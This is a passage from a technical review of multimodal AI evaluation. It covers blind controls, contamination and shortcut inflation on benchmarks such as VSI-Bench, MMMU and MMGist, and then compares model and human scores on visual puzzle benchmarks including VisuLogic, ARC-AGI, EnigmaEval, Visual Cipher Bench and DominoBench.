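| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
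| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary blind control, which tests the model without training it first, would have missed part of the score that can be earned without seeing the image. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored 25.5, about the same as on MMStar. After training, its score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

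MMMU shows the reverse pattern. Its questions come from many sources and share few templates, so the model learned little from them. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mainly to knowledge from pretraining, but their method can't rule out contamination because it detects patterns shared across questions rather than individual questions a model has memorized.

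A model can learn a benchmark's patterns without training on its test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. The first figure alone might lead a developer to think that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

Removing 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, such as those about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind, made the test harder to answer blind. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But scores on the two versions are not comparable, because the filter also changed what the test covers. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty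 questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

### MMGist: filtering 18 benchmarks at once

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) checked 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, HallusionBench, OCRBench and DynaMath. Five smaller models from different companies answered each item eight times from the text alone. They averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. Corrected for chance using Chen and colleagues' guessing rates for these tests, the scores are about 0.56 and 0.37.

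Twelve models, from small to leading ones, also averaged over 90% on nearly half of the items (49.7%), so those items hardly separate them. Every model failed on 695 other items, and reviewers found that 27.8% of these were faulty, with problems such as a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question.

Yuan and colleagues built a smaller benchmark, MMGist, by applying three filters in turn.

| Filter | Items removed | Items left |
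|---|---|---|
| Text only: blind accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no items | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation: accuracy above 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Faults: wrong, ambiguous or hard-to-score items, confirmed by people | 1,569 | 7,262 |

MMMU kept 15.7% of its items, while ZeroBench, the deliberately difficult set of visual questions, kept 96.0%.

The average score of 27 models was about 20 points lower on MMGist than on the original pool, but their order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98, and 21 models moved by at most one place. The correlation is this high partly because the models vary so widely, from 2 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, it suggests that shortcuts and easy items inflate most models' scores together. A ranking may then be roughly right even when the scores overstate what the models can do.

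Scores were most inflated on tests of specialist knowledge, where the average fell from 72.9% to 40.3%. On visual logic, it fell from 31.1% to 22.5%. Visual logic scores had less room to fall because fewer of the items were saturated, but their relative fall was also smaller (28% against 45%).

### How much is contamination?

Benchmarks and training data overlap. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) examined benchmark images that also appear in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The text overlapped too for 65% of these images in SEED-Bench, 86% in MMBench and 96% in MME. But the same check flagged 40% to 70% of the most heavily altered questions, even though they were newly generated. The check must therefore count similar text as well as copied items, so overlap alone doesn't show that a model memorized an answer.

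*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,548 Vietnamese questions from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. When five proprietary models answered without the images, their average score fell from 72.7% to 51.5%, compared with 25.9% for guessing. The models kept 71% of their accuracy, or 55% after correcting for chance.

The researchers then sorted two models' blind responses by how the model reached its answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, 78% relied on subject knowledge or on eliminating options, 5% were random guesses and 7% concerned questions that didn't need the picture. In the remaining 10%, the model claimed to remember the question. It was right in only 54% of those cases, and a manual check of all 253 claims found 56 questions that matched the exam it named. Removing these 56 questions changed the average score with pictures by 0.06 points.

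Dang and colleagues conclude that the blind score reflects ordinary test-taking and not contamination. Their evidence for test-taking is good, but they checked for contamination only on questions that a model reported as remembered. A model could reproduce a memorized answer and still generate a plausible argument for it, as the models in *Mirage* described images they had never received.

In *KMMMU* (2026), Lee, Son and colleagues tested whether models had memorized their Korean exam questions by giving them the first 35% of a question and asking for the rest. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Pro mostly refused. Gemini 3 Flash tried more often, but its average accuracy score was at most 19 out of 100 on each of the four sources, and naming the exam and year did not consistently help. The low scores make word-for-word memorization less likely, but the refusals are not evidence either way.

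Models also lost more than half of their score on KMMMU without images. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5 Mini from 21.3% to 9.8%. These results seem to come from the 627 hardest questions, because the scores with images match those for that subset. Lee and colleagues chose these questions because a series of models got them wrong. This removes most questions with an easy shortcut and leaves many whose most plausible option is wrong. The large drop is therefore partly due to this selection, and exam questions in general may be easier to answer without images.

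Some other tests depend strongly on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 points without the image, even on the easiest version of the questions. Newer models can still score high without images on other tests. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with images and 54.3% without them.

### What a blind control can show about reasoning

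A model's score without images shows how much of its full score can be explained without vision, but not how it reached its answers when it had the images. If a model scores 80% with images and 50% without, it may still use the image whenever it has one, and fall back on knowledge or elimination when it doesn't. We therefore can't conclude that it used the images for only 30% of the questions.

On VMMU, 42% of the five models' errors with the picture repeated the answer they had given without it. Dang and colleagues see this as a sign that the models relied on their expectations and ignored the picture. Some repeats would occur by chance, since a four-option question has only three wrong answers, and a model may choose the same plausible wrong option both times.

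A low blind score can also mislead. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when an image is blank or doesn't fit the question. On MMStar, the share of these cases in which a model answered as if it had the right image fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while its accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point. A model trained this way would score low in a blind control, but it could still rely on the text whenever a suitable image is present.

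A model that answers correctly without the image may still have reasoned. If a question gives the two shorter sides of a right triangle and asks for the longest, the model can calculate it without the diagram. Such a question may test mathematics well but vision poorly. Lee and colleagues found science questions of this kind among those that GPT-5 Mini answered without the image.

Most importantly for multi-step reasoning, a blind control doesn't measure how many steps a question requires. Without seeing the grid of arrows from the previous section, a model could do little better than guess on either the one-step or the ten-step question, so both would pass.

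## How do models score on visual puzzles that need little knowledge?

The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in some tests that need little knowledge, but fewer than half in others. On ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from examples on colored grids, the best score is 95.8%. On VisuLogic, whose puzzles resemble those in aptitude tests, the highest score in a February 2026 comparison was 47.4%, a little below the average for graduate students.

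The tests also differ in what the solver must do. Some puzzles require finding a hidden pattern, others require working out what follows from stated rules, and puzzle hunts require discovering both the task and the method.

### Finding a pattern

A puzzle might show a row with a triangle containing one dot, a square containing two, a pentagon containing three, and a blank. The answer is a hexagon containing four dots. The solver has to count the sides and dots, notice that both increase by one, and apply that rule to the blank, so the reasoning depth is about 3. A less obvious rule, such as one about symmetry, would make the puzzle harder without adding a step.

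Jin and colleagues describe PuzzleVQA as 2,000 puzzle questions from 20 templates, about numbers, colors, shapes and sizes, one at a time or in pairs. *MM-IQ* (Cai, Yang and Hu, 2025) has 2,710 items modeled on IQ tests and divided into eight kinds of reasoning. The best model scored 27.5% on it, barely better than guessing.

Each task in the ARC-AGI tests shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must produce the "after" grid for a new case. In one pair, a blue cell might move from the top of a column to the bottom. In another, a red cell might move down until it meets a gray one. The rule would be that colored cells fall until something stops them. There are no answer options and every cell must be right, so guessing scores almost nothing.

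### VisuLogic and its caption test

*VisuLogic* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 four-option puzzles from public websites, sorted into six categories. The table compares people with Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, which in April 2025 was the best model not trained on VisuLogic's practice set.

| Category | Items | What the solver must work out | People | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 353 | How numbers of points, lines or angles change | 45.3% | 28.1% |
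| Spatiality | 231 | How flat shapes fold or solids fit together | 52.7% | 23.8% |
| Position | 136 | How parts shift, turn or flip | 71.1% | 29.1% |
| Attribute | 82 | Symmetry, curvature, open or closed shapes | 50.0% | 25.1% |
| Style | 90 | How shapes overlay or subtract from each other | 47.5% | 32.1% |
| Other | 108 | Puzzles with letters and special symbols | 44.2% | 35.0% |
| All | 1,000 | | 51.4% | 28.1% |

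Guessing gives 24.9%, and most models scored below 30%. Doubao's lead over guessing is only slightly larger than the margin of error for 1,000 items. Because Doubao scored highest of about twenty models, luck could explain much of that lead.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a caption could replace the picture. GPT-4o described each image in detail, and eight text-only language models answered from the description. The models scored between 22.8% and 28.0%, which led the researchers to conclude that reasoning over text is not enough for these puzzles.

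That conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. GPT-4o scored only 26.3% with the pictures themselves. If models score near chance with the image, replacing it with a caption can't lower their scores much, however bad the caption is.

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* runs a better version of the test, giving Qwen3-VL-32B captions instead of images on several benchmarks. The model lost 48% of its accuracy on VisReason, the paper's own benchmark, but less than 6.4% on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista. More precise captions, with the coordinates of every shape, might have preserved more of the VisReason score. Still, ordinary captions contain most of what the model needs for the other three benchmarks and much less of what it needs for VisReason.

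Hints helped people far more than models on VisuLogic. GPT-4o turned the reference solutions into hints that pointed towards the method without giving the answer. With hints, people's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 83.6%, while Doubao's rose from 28.1% to 37.0%. People's main obstacle therefore seems to be finding the method, whereas the models of early 2025 usually failed even with hints. Asking models to reason step by step changed their overall scores by at most 1.2 points.

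Scores have risen since then. In ByteDance's *Seed2.0* results from February 2026, Seed2.0 Pro scored 47.4% on VisuLogic, Gemini 3 Pro 39.0%, GPT-5.2 37.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 27.6%. Corrected for chance, the best result rose from 0.04 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 for people.

### ARC-AGI with numbers and with images

The standard ARC-AGI format gives each grid as rows of numbers, one number per color, so a model can take the test without seeing a picture. ByteDance also reports scores for versions that show the grids as images.

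| Model | ARC-AGI-1, standard | ARC-AGI-1, images | ARC-AGI-2, standard | ARC-AGI-2, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.9% | 93.1% | 57.5% | 54.4% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 85.4% | 88.8% | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 75.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.2 and Seed2.0 Pro did about as well with images as with numbers, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 to 16 points lower with images. A high standard score is good evidence that a model can find and apply the rule, but weaker evidence that it can do so from a picture.

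The best models now score close to the maximum on both versions of the standard test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ten entries tied at the top score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8%, followed by GPT-6 at 95.0% and Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol at 94.2% each. The tests still separate weaker models. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026.

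### Applying stated rules

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose a picture shows the large and medium disks on the left peg and the small one on the right peg, and the question is how many moves it takes to bring all three to the right peg. The shortest solution is:

1. Medium disk to the middle peg
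2. Small disk to the middle peg
3. Large disk to the right peg
4. Small disk to the left peg
5. Medium disk to the right peg
6. Small disk to the right peg

The answer is 6. Each move depends on the position the previous one left, so the solution is a much longer chain of steps than in the dots puzzle. A full stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a model that recalled this formula without checking the picture would wrongly answer 7.

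AlgoPuzzleVQA has 1,800 questions across 18 families of such puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, mazes, map coloring and box pushing. VGRP-Bench (2025) uses grid puzzles. Because the rules are fixed, a program can check every answer, and researchers can lengthen the chain of reasoning by adding disks or enlarging the grid.

LogicVista is a set of about 500 multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning. Xu and colleagues criticize it for relying mostly on questions that need a single inference. ByteDance lists scores of 81.9% for Seed2.0 Pro, 81.0% for GPT-5.2 and 80.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but on a test of this size the differences are too small to rank the models. If Xu and colleagues are right, these good scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle long chains of reasoning.

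VisReason includes a more demanding example, Sudoku. GPT-5.2 solved 38.2% of these puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro 30.0%, while people solved 45.6%. Not knowing the rules probably doesn't explain the models' errors, because three other models solved all ten easy Sudokus and all ten easy board-game problems they were given.

### EnigmaEval: puzzles without instructions

In a puzzle hunt, teams solve puzzles that often come without instructions. A simple one might show five animals with a number under each: a snake (2), a horse (2), a shark (4), a tiger (1) and a cheetah (2). The solver has to name the animals, guess that each number picks a letter from the name, and read off N-O-R-T-H. That word might be a clue to a map on the same page. If the solver mistakes the cheetah for a leopard, the last letter is wrong.

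Scale AI's *EnigmaEval* page describes 1,184 puzzles from eight sources, in two sets:

- **Normal (949 puzzles):** from events that range from beginner-friendly to advanced, including one that teams play in pubs.
- **Hard (235 puzzles):** mostly from long events for experienced solvers, such as the MIT Mystery Hunt. They take five or more complex steps and offer few ways to check an intermediate answer.

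Of the tests in this section, EnigmaEval best meets the condition of many dependent inferences. But its puzzles also draw on wordplay, culture and many fields of knowledge, so it does not test multi-step reasoning alone.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the normal set, 7.05%, but solved none of the hard puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only one of the twelve models to solve any hard puzzles, averaging 0.14% over three runs, or one correct answer in 705 attempts.

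Claude Fable 5 now leads Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* leaderboard with 39.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 36.8%. The interval around each score extends nearly 3 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. No GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model is in the top five.

These scores combine the normal and hard sets. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, frontier models still scored near zero on the hard set as of July 2026. If Claude Fable 5 solved none of the hard puzzles, it solved about 49% of the normal ones to reach 39.3% overall. But Scale AI's separate scores for each set date from early 2025, so the strongest models may have started to solve some hard puzzles since.

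Contamination also makes the scores uncertain. Models may have seen the puzzles in training, because Scale AI collected them from online archives and many models on the leaderboard came out after the benchmark did. Epoch AI notes that Scale marks the results of these newer models with a warning. Anyone has been able to download the dataset since July 2026, which makes future scores even harder to interpret. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) uses 40 original puzzles instead of old ones.

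### PuzzleBench: fresh items from software

*PuzzleBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses software to generate new puzzles on demand. The software picks material such as icons, letters or numbers, arranges it by the rules of a task, and calculates the answer from the arrangement. The first release has 11,840 items in six tasks: counting an icon, counting the different Chinese characters, finding a word in a grid of letters, adding up a grid of numbers, choosing a missing tile, and counting the differences between two pictures.

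New puzzles prevent a model from recalling a particular answer, but they can still contain shortcuts. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the correct answer was always option B, except in the word search, where it was always A. When they shuffled the answer positions, the score of the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 51.9% to 48.3%. Guessing would score about 30%.

Scores on the number grids depend heavily on the format. Qwen-VL-Max scored 70.6% with the answer always in position B, 36.9% with shuffled positions, and 0% when it had to give the sum without options. The options are always the right sum and the numbers 10 less, 10 more and 20 more than it. If shuffling changes only their order, a model could answer every question correctly without looking at the grid by choosing the second-smallest number.

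PuzzleBench addresses contamination better than it tests multi-step reasoning. Most of its tasks consist of searching and counting, so a larger grid adds more cells to check but doesn't necessarily make one inference depend on another. Accuracy still fell as the grids grew from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, possibly because the symbols were small or the models miscounted.

Zhang and colleagues also generated about 5,000 new pictures from the captions of 1,000 COCO photographs and made tile and difference puzzles from both sets. In most cases, Qwen models scored lower on puzzles made from the new pictures. Familiarity with COCO could explain this, but generated pictures may also be harder to compare.

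### VisReason: everyday scenes

VisReason (May 2026) has 1,505 questions in ten categories, such as finding the differences between two scenes, judging a board-game position and combining clues in a picture. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models, with 47.5%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 35.5%. People scored 71.4%. The researchers ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort to save money, so these models might have done better at a higher setting. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 28.1% at low effort to 33.2% at high.

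Part of the human lead comes from the answer format. In two categories, the model must draw boxes around objects, and a box counts only if it and the reference box overlap by more than half of the area they cover together. On spotting differences, people scored 77.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.8%. A model that noticed a missing grape but placed the box badly would get no credit.

The published average gives each category equal weight, so these two categories make up a fifth of it but contain only 9% of the questions. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro would average 53.3% and people 69.3%, which would narrow the gap from 24 points to 16.

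The geolocation category also fits poorly with the aim of excluding outside knowledge, because working out where a scene is depends on knowing what different places look like. Gemini 3 Pro did best there, with 76.0% against 80.0% for people.

### Which tests have models largely solved?

The table compares the best score at release with the latest score. For the ARC-AGI tests, it uses February 2026 scores instead of release scores.

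| Test | Earlier score | Latest score | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 89.9% (February 2026) | 98.5% (November 2026) | About 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 57.5% (February 2026) | 95.8% (November 2026) | About 0% | – |
| LogicVista | – | 81.9% (February 2026) | – | – |
| VisuLogic | 28.1% (April 2025) | 47.4% (February 2026) | 24.9% | 51.4% |
| EnigmaEval | 5.7% (early 2025) | 39.3% (October 2026) | About 0% | – |
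| VisReason | 47.5% (May 2026) | – | Low, mixed formats | 71.4% |
| PuzzleBench, shuffled options | 48.3% (2025) | – | 29.6% | – |
| MM-IQ | 27.5% (February 2025) | – | About 25% | – |

Models have largely solved ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and they answer about four in five LogicVista questions correctly. VisuLogic and EnigmaEval remain unsolved despite large gains. VisReason is also unsolved, judging by the scores from its release. The figures for MM-IQ and PuzzleBench come from models that are well over a year old, so they don't show the limits of current models.

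### What a higher score can mean

A model can improve on a puzzle test because it reasons better, has practiced on similar puzzles, or has new tools. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of practice. They collected another 4,296 puzzles from the same kinds of sources as VisuLogic and used them for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. InternVL2.5-38B's score rose from 25.5% to 31.1%, above every other model in the study. Training the same model to imitate correct answers raised its score only to 27.9%.

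The gain of 5.6 points is too small to explain 47.4%, but a developer could train a model on far more practice puzzles. Developers seldom publish enough detail about their training data to show how much of an improvement came from such practice.

In ByteDance's results, the score on ARC-AGI-1 images rose from 31.4% for Seed1.8 to 88.8% for Seed2.0 Pro. Scores rose much less on VisuLogic (35.8% to 47.4%) and LogicVista (78.3% to 81.9%). LogicVista had less room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the small gain on VisuLogic. The uneven gains suggest that much of the progress was specific to colored grids, perhaps from training on them or reading their cells better.

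Which model scores higher also depends on the test. Seed2.0 Lite beat GPT-5.2 on VisuLogic, 47.3% to 37.0%, but lost to it on ARC-AGI-2 images, 28.3% to 54.4%. The two tests therefore do not measure a single "visual reasoning" ability.

ARC-AGI-2 provides the strongest evidence that models' reasoning has improved. Its tasks have different rules, so memorizing the solution to one helps little with the next, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all scored above 93%. Practice on many similar grids may still have contributed to these scores. If scores rose at the same time on several unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, that would be more convincing evidence of general improvement.

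Tools can raise a score without any change to the model, as they did for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on VisualPuzzles. Comparing an old score without tools to a new one with them would therefore exaggerate how much the model itself improved.

### Why human scores differ

A human score depends on who took the test and how long they had. For VisuLogic, 100 graduate students in science and engineering each answered 10 random questions, with 2 to 5 minutes per question. They averaged 51.4% under this time pressure. The jump to 83.6% with hints suggests that people could solve many more of the puzzles if they had longer to search for the idea. A model that scores 55% would beat these students' average, but not necessarily the score of someone with much more time.

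VisReason tested only ten people, also graduate students, and assigned each of them the categories they were good at. Their score of 71.4% is therefore closer to what a team of specialists would get than to what a typical person would, so comparing it with the human score of 51.4% on VisuLogic can't show which test is harder for people.

EnigmaEval's human comparison is a length of time instead of a percentage. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *ENIGMAEVAL* that skilled teams typically need hours to days for each puzzle. This can't apply to the easiest puzzles, because by Scale AI's own description, inexperienced teams at the pub event eat and drink while they play and still finish about seven puzzles in under two hours, or roughly 17 minutes each.

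## When a model fails, is the fault in seeing, in finding the rule or in carrying out the steps?

When the strongest models of late 2026 fail on a hard visual puzzle, it is usually because they never find its rule. When they mispredict a chain reaction, they usually haven't worked out the quantity that decides it. Errors of seeing are more common on short tasks that nearly everyone finds easy. This evidence comes from four benchmarks published in 2026, and their results are not fully consistent.

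### Three ways to locate a failure

Suppose a model gives the wrong letter for the grid of arrows described earlier, where the task is to follow the arrows for ten moves. It may have misread an arrow, misunderstood what to do with the arrows, or lost its place. Researchers can't tell which from the wrong letter alone, so they change one thing about the item and ask again.

Researchers can replace the image with exact text. If the model then succeeds, it was probably misreading the picture. They can also add hints of increasing strength, from a reminder to look carefully up to a full statement of the rule, and note which hint is enough. Or they can make a minimal pair, two puzzles that differ in one detail. For example, turning the arrow in square O from up to right changes the answer from H to P, so a model that gives the same letter for both grids has missed the effect of that arrow.

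The results are harder to interpret when several things go wrong at once. Let s be the probability that a model reads the picture correctly, f the probability that it then finds the rule, and e the probability that it then carries out the steps. Leaving lucky guesses aside, it solves the item with probability:

s × f × e

If a model reads 80% of the pictures correctly, finds the rule in 20% of those, and then carries out the steps correctly 70% of the time, it solves 11% of the items. Replacing the pictures with exact text descriptions would raise its score to only 14%, even though it misreads one picture in five. Keeping the pictures but giving it the rule would raise the score to 56%. A small gain from text therefore doesn't prove that a model sees well, because the model may still fail at a later stage on the items it had misread.

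Some pictures also have no fair text version. For a tangle of crossing lines, a short description would have to include where each line ends, which gives away the answer. A full list of coordinates would turn the item into a geometry problem.

### Visual Cipher Bench: puzzles without instructions

*Visual Cipher Bench* (November 2026) gives the model one to three black-and-white drawings per puzzle and asks for a final answer without explaining what to do. The model has 60 minutes in an offline sandbox, where it can inspect the drawings and run code. It gets no feedback while it works, and only an exact match counts as correct.

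The 40 puzzles fall into four groups of ten. Spatial puzzles involve operations such as folding and rotation, which the drawings usually show. Logic puzzles require deductions under constraints, for example on a grid or a path. Rule-induction puzzles require the solver to work out a new rule or cipher from examples. Knowledge puzzles require the solver to recognize a convention such as Morse code or a kind of wordplay.

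One knowledge puzzle has 15 numbered seals, with arrows linking them to each other and to pictures. The solver has to discover that each seal stands for a word and that each arrow joins two words into a compound. Seal 3 points to pictures of a horn and a box, so it could be SHOE (shoehorn, shoebox) or POST (posthorn, postbox). The solver needs the whole puzzle to choose between them, because all 15 words must form one closed loop of compounds, and the only such loop includes HORSE, SHOE and STRING in that order.

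GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the eight models, 26.7%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.7% each. Each of the other five solved at most one puzzle across three runs of all 40, even at its best setting. With so few puzzles, the confidence interval around the top score extends up to 14 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

Most of the leading models' points came from the spatial puzzles. Astra solved 80.0% of those, but no model scored above 13.3% in any other group. Rule induction was the hardest group, with only 5 of 870 attempts succeeding across all models and levels of reasoning effort. Some of those 5 were guesses based on the puzzle's theme.

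### What happened when models received the rule

The researchers then chose ten of the puzzles and wrote a hint for each that states its core rule without giving the answer or any intermediate result. Extra text might help for other reasons, so they also wrote a control hint that describes only how to represent the puzzle's state. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the weaker GPT-6 Luna attempted each puzzle three times under each condition.

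The table combines the three models. The number of puzzles in each group is inferred from the percentages.

| Group | Puzzles | No hint | Control hint | Rule hint | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2 | 38.9% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Logic | 3 | 3.7% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Rule induction | 3 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Knowledge | 2 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
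| All | 10 | 12.2% | 16.7% | 51.1% | 57.8% |

The rule hint raised accuracy from 12.2% to 51.1%, while the control hint raised it only to 16.7%. The models therefore benefited from the rule itself, not just from having more text. They also ran out of time less often, in 29 of 90 attempts instead of 51.

About two thirds of the improvement comes from the three rule-induction puzzles. On the other seven, the rule hint raised accuracy from 17% to 37%. The 85.2% for rule induction is 23 correct answers in 27 attempts, but those attempts were all at the same three puzzles, and a different three might have given a much lower figure.

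Even so, Astra and Sol must have solved those three rule-induction puzzles in all 18 of their attempts with the rule hint. The three models together gave 23 correct answers on these puzzles with the hint. Luna gave only 5 across all ten puzzles, so all 5 must have been on these three, and the other 18 must have come from Astra and Sol. Without a hint, Astra and Sol had failed in all 18 attempts. Both models must therefore have been able to read these drawings and carry out the remaining steps, but lacked the rule.

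If most of the work in a rule-induction puzzle lies in finding the rule, a hint that gives the rule leaves few steps to carry out. Success after such a hint is then weak evidence that a model can sustain a long chain of inferences.

Logic puzzles gave the opposite result. By the same calculation, Astra and Sol succeeded in 6 of 18 attempts with the rule hint and 1 of 18 without it, so knowing the rule was usually not enough. The researchers read selected runs and found that agents on such puzzles often tried every combination instead of using the constraints to rule options out, and ran out of time.

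Wrong answers in the selected runs came more often from incomplete checking than from calculation errors, which were rare. An agent would find a rule that explained some of the examples and submit an answer without checking the others. Successful agents wrote down several candidate rules and tested each one against every example.

### DominoBench: predicting a chain reaction

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) combines all three ways of locating a failure. Each item is a drawing of a scene at rest on a visible grid, and the question is who dies if person A pushes a ball. The push starts a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as ledges, pendulums, seesaws with spikes and rows of dominoes. A physics simulator computes the outcome.

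The 854 items form 427 minimal pairs. The two scenes in a pair differ in a single measurement by one to three small grid steps, enough to change one person's fate. Ferrara calls this person the deciding person. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw whose spikes hang over person C. If the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the seesaw tips and C dies, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw stays put. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the opposite outcome in each scene.

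The model receives each item at four levels of help:

1. No hint, although the instructions already ask it to check any quantity that could change the outcome.
2. A reminder to consider the quantitative details in the picture.
3. A pointer to the deciding step, such as whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight.
4. The written-out calculation, with the quantities it needs. For the seesaw, this includes the turning effect that the ball must exceed, about 1.85.

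The table shows results on all 854 items, with the picture.

| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, calculation | Both scenes right, no hint | Both scenes right, calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59% | 82% | 16% | 34% |
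| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 76% | 1% | 15% |

A model that gives the same answer for both scenes scores 50% on the deciding person and 0% on pairs. A model that tossed a coin for the deciding person and got everyone else right would solve 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved fewer than that without hints. It and three other Claude models gave identical answers to both scenes in 50% to 69% of pairs, so they often missed the effect of the change. They were also overconfident, since they were right only 59% to 63% of the time when they put the deciding person's chance of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less.

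Even with the calculation, every model in the table solved fewer than half of the pairs. A pair counts as solved only if the model correctly predicts every person's fate in both scenes, but the hint covers only one person.

### Exact text barely helped, but the calculation did

On a subset of 124 items, Ferrara gave three Claude 5.5 models the exact coordinates of every object instead of the picture. Without hints, the models were right about the deciding person in 60% to 64% of items with the coordinates and 57% to 59% with the picture. Ferrara concludes that misreading the picture explains few of the errors.

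That comparison is weaker than it looks, because both sets of scores are close to chance. A rise from 58% to 64% would take chance-corrected accuracy from 0.16 to 0.28, a large relative gain, but with only 124 items each score has a confidence interval of nearly 9 points either way, so the text may not have helped at all. The scores with the written-out calculation support Ferrara's conclusion better. With that hint, the same models scored 82% to 91% with the picture and 79% to 86% with the text, so having to read the picture did not lower their scores, although the hint supplied some of the numbers.

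With the picture, pointing to the deciding step raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 58% to 73%, but raised Opus 5.5's only from 59% to 65% and Haiku 5.5's from 57% to 59%. The calculation helped all three much more. With the calculation, the frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored between 80% and 92% on the deciding person, with Gemini 4 Argon highest on the subset.

However, the last hint does more than name a formula. It also supplies quantities that a still picture can't show, such as the speed at which a ball reaches a ledge. Imagine a ball that starts rolling at 1.5 squares per second, the speed in DominoBench's rules. It goes down a ramp that drops by 1 square, leaves the edge horizontally and falls 2 squares. For a solid disk that rolls without slipping, under gravity of 9.81 squares per second squared:

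speed at the edge = √(1.5² + (4/3) × 9.81 × 1) ≈ 3.9 squares per second

landing distance = 3.9 × √(2 × 2 / 9.81) ≈ 2.5 squares

A hint that gives the speed leaves only the second line to calculate. In many items, the ball or the motion it started passes through several mechanisms before the deciding one, so the hint can replace much of the chain. The high scores show that models can usually complete the deciding step when they have its inputs, but not whether they had previously chosen the wrong formula or made a mistake in working out the speed. Ferrara did not measure how well models estimate such quantities.

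Some models also made mistakes when given the calculation. The four Claude models that answered every item scored at least 84% on pits and seesaws with this hint, but only 61% to 68% on pendulums and 71% to 72% on jumps, where the calculation splits into different cases. The two GPT-6 models gained just 5 or 6 points from the hint. They may already do much of the calculation unaided, but that doesn't explain why they finished behind the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

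Ferrara did not test people either, so the scores are not evidence that models are worse than people at this task. Every pair is close to a tipping point, and a person judging by eye might also do badly.

### BabyVision: picture puzzles for children

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) used tasks that young children can do. They started from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, then collected 388 items of 22 types. Annotators rejected pictures that depended on reading or cultural knowledge. The table shows accuracy on five of the types in January 2026.

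| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the different one | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Find the same one | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Follow lines through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Count stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| All 22 types | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

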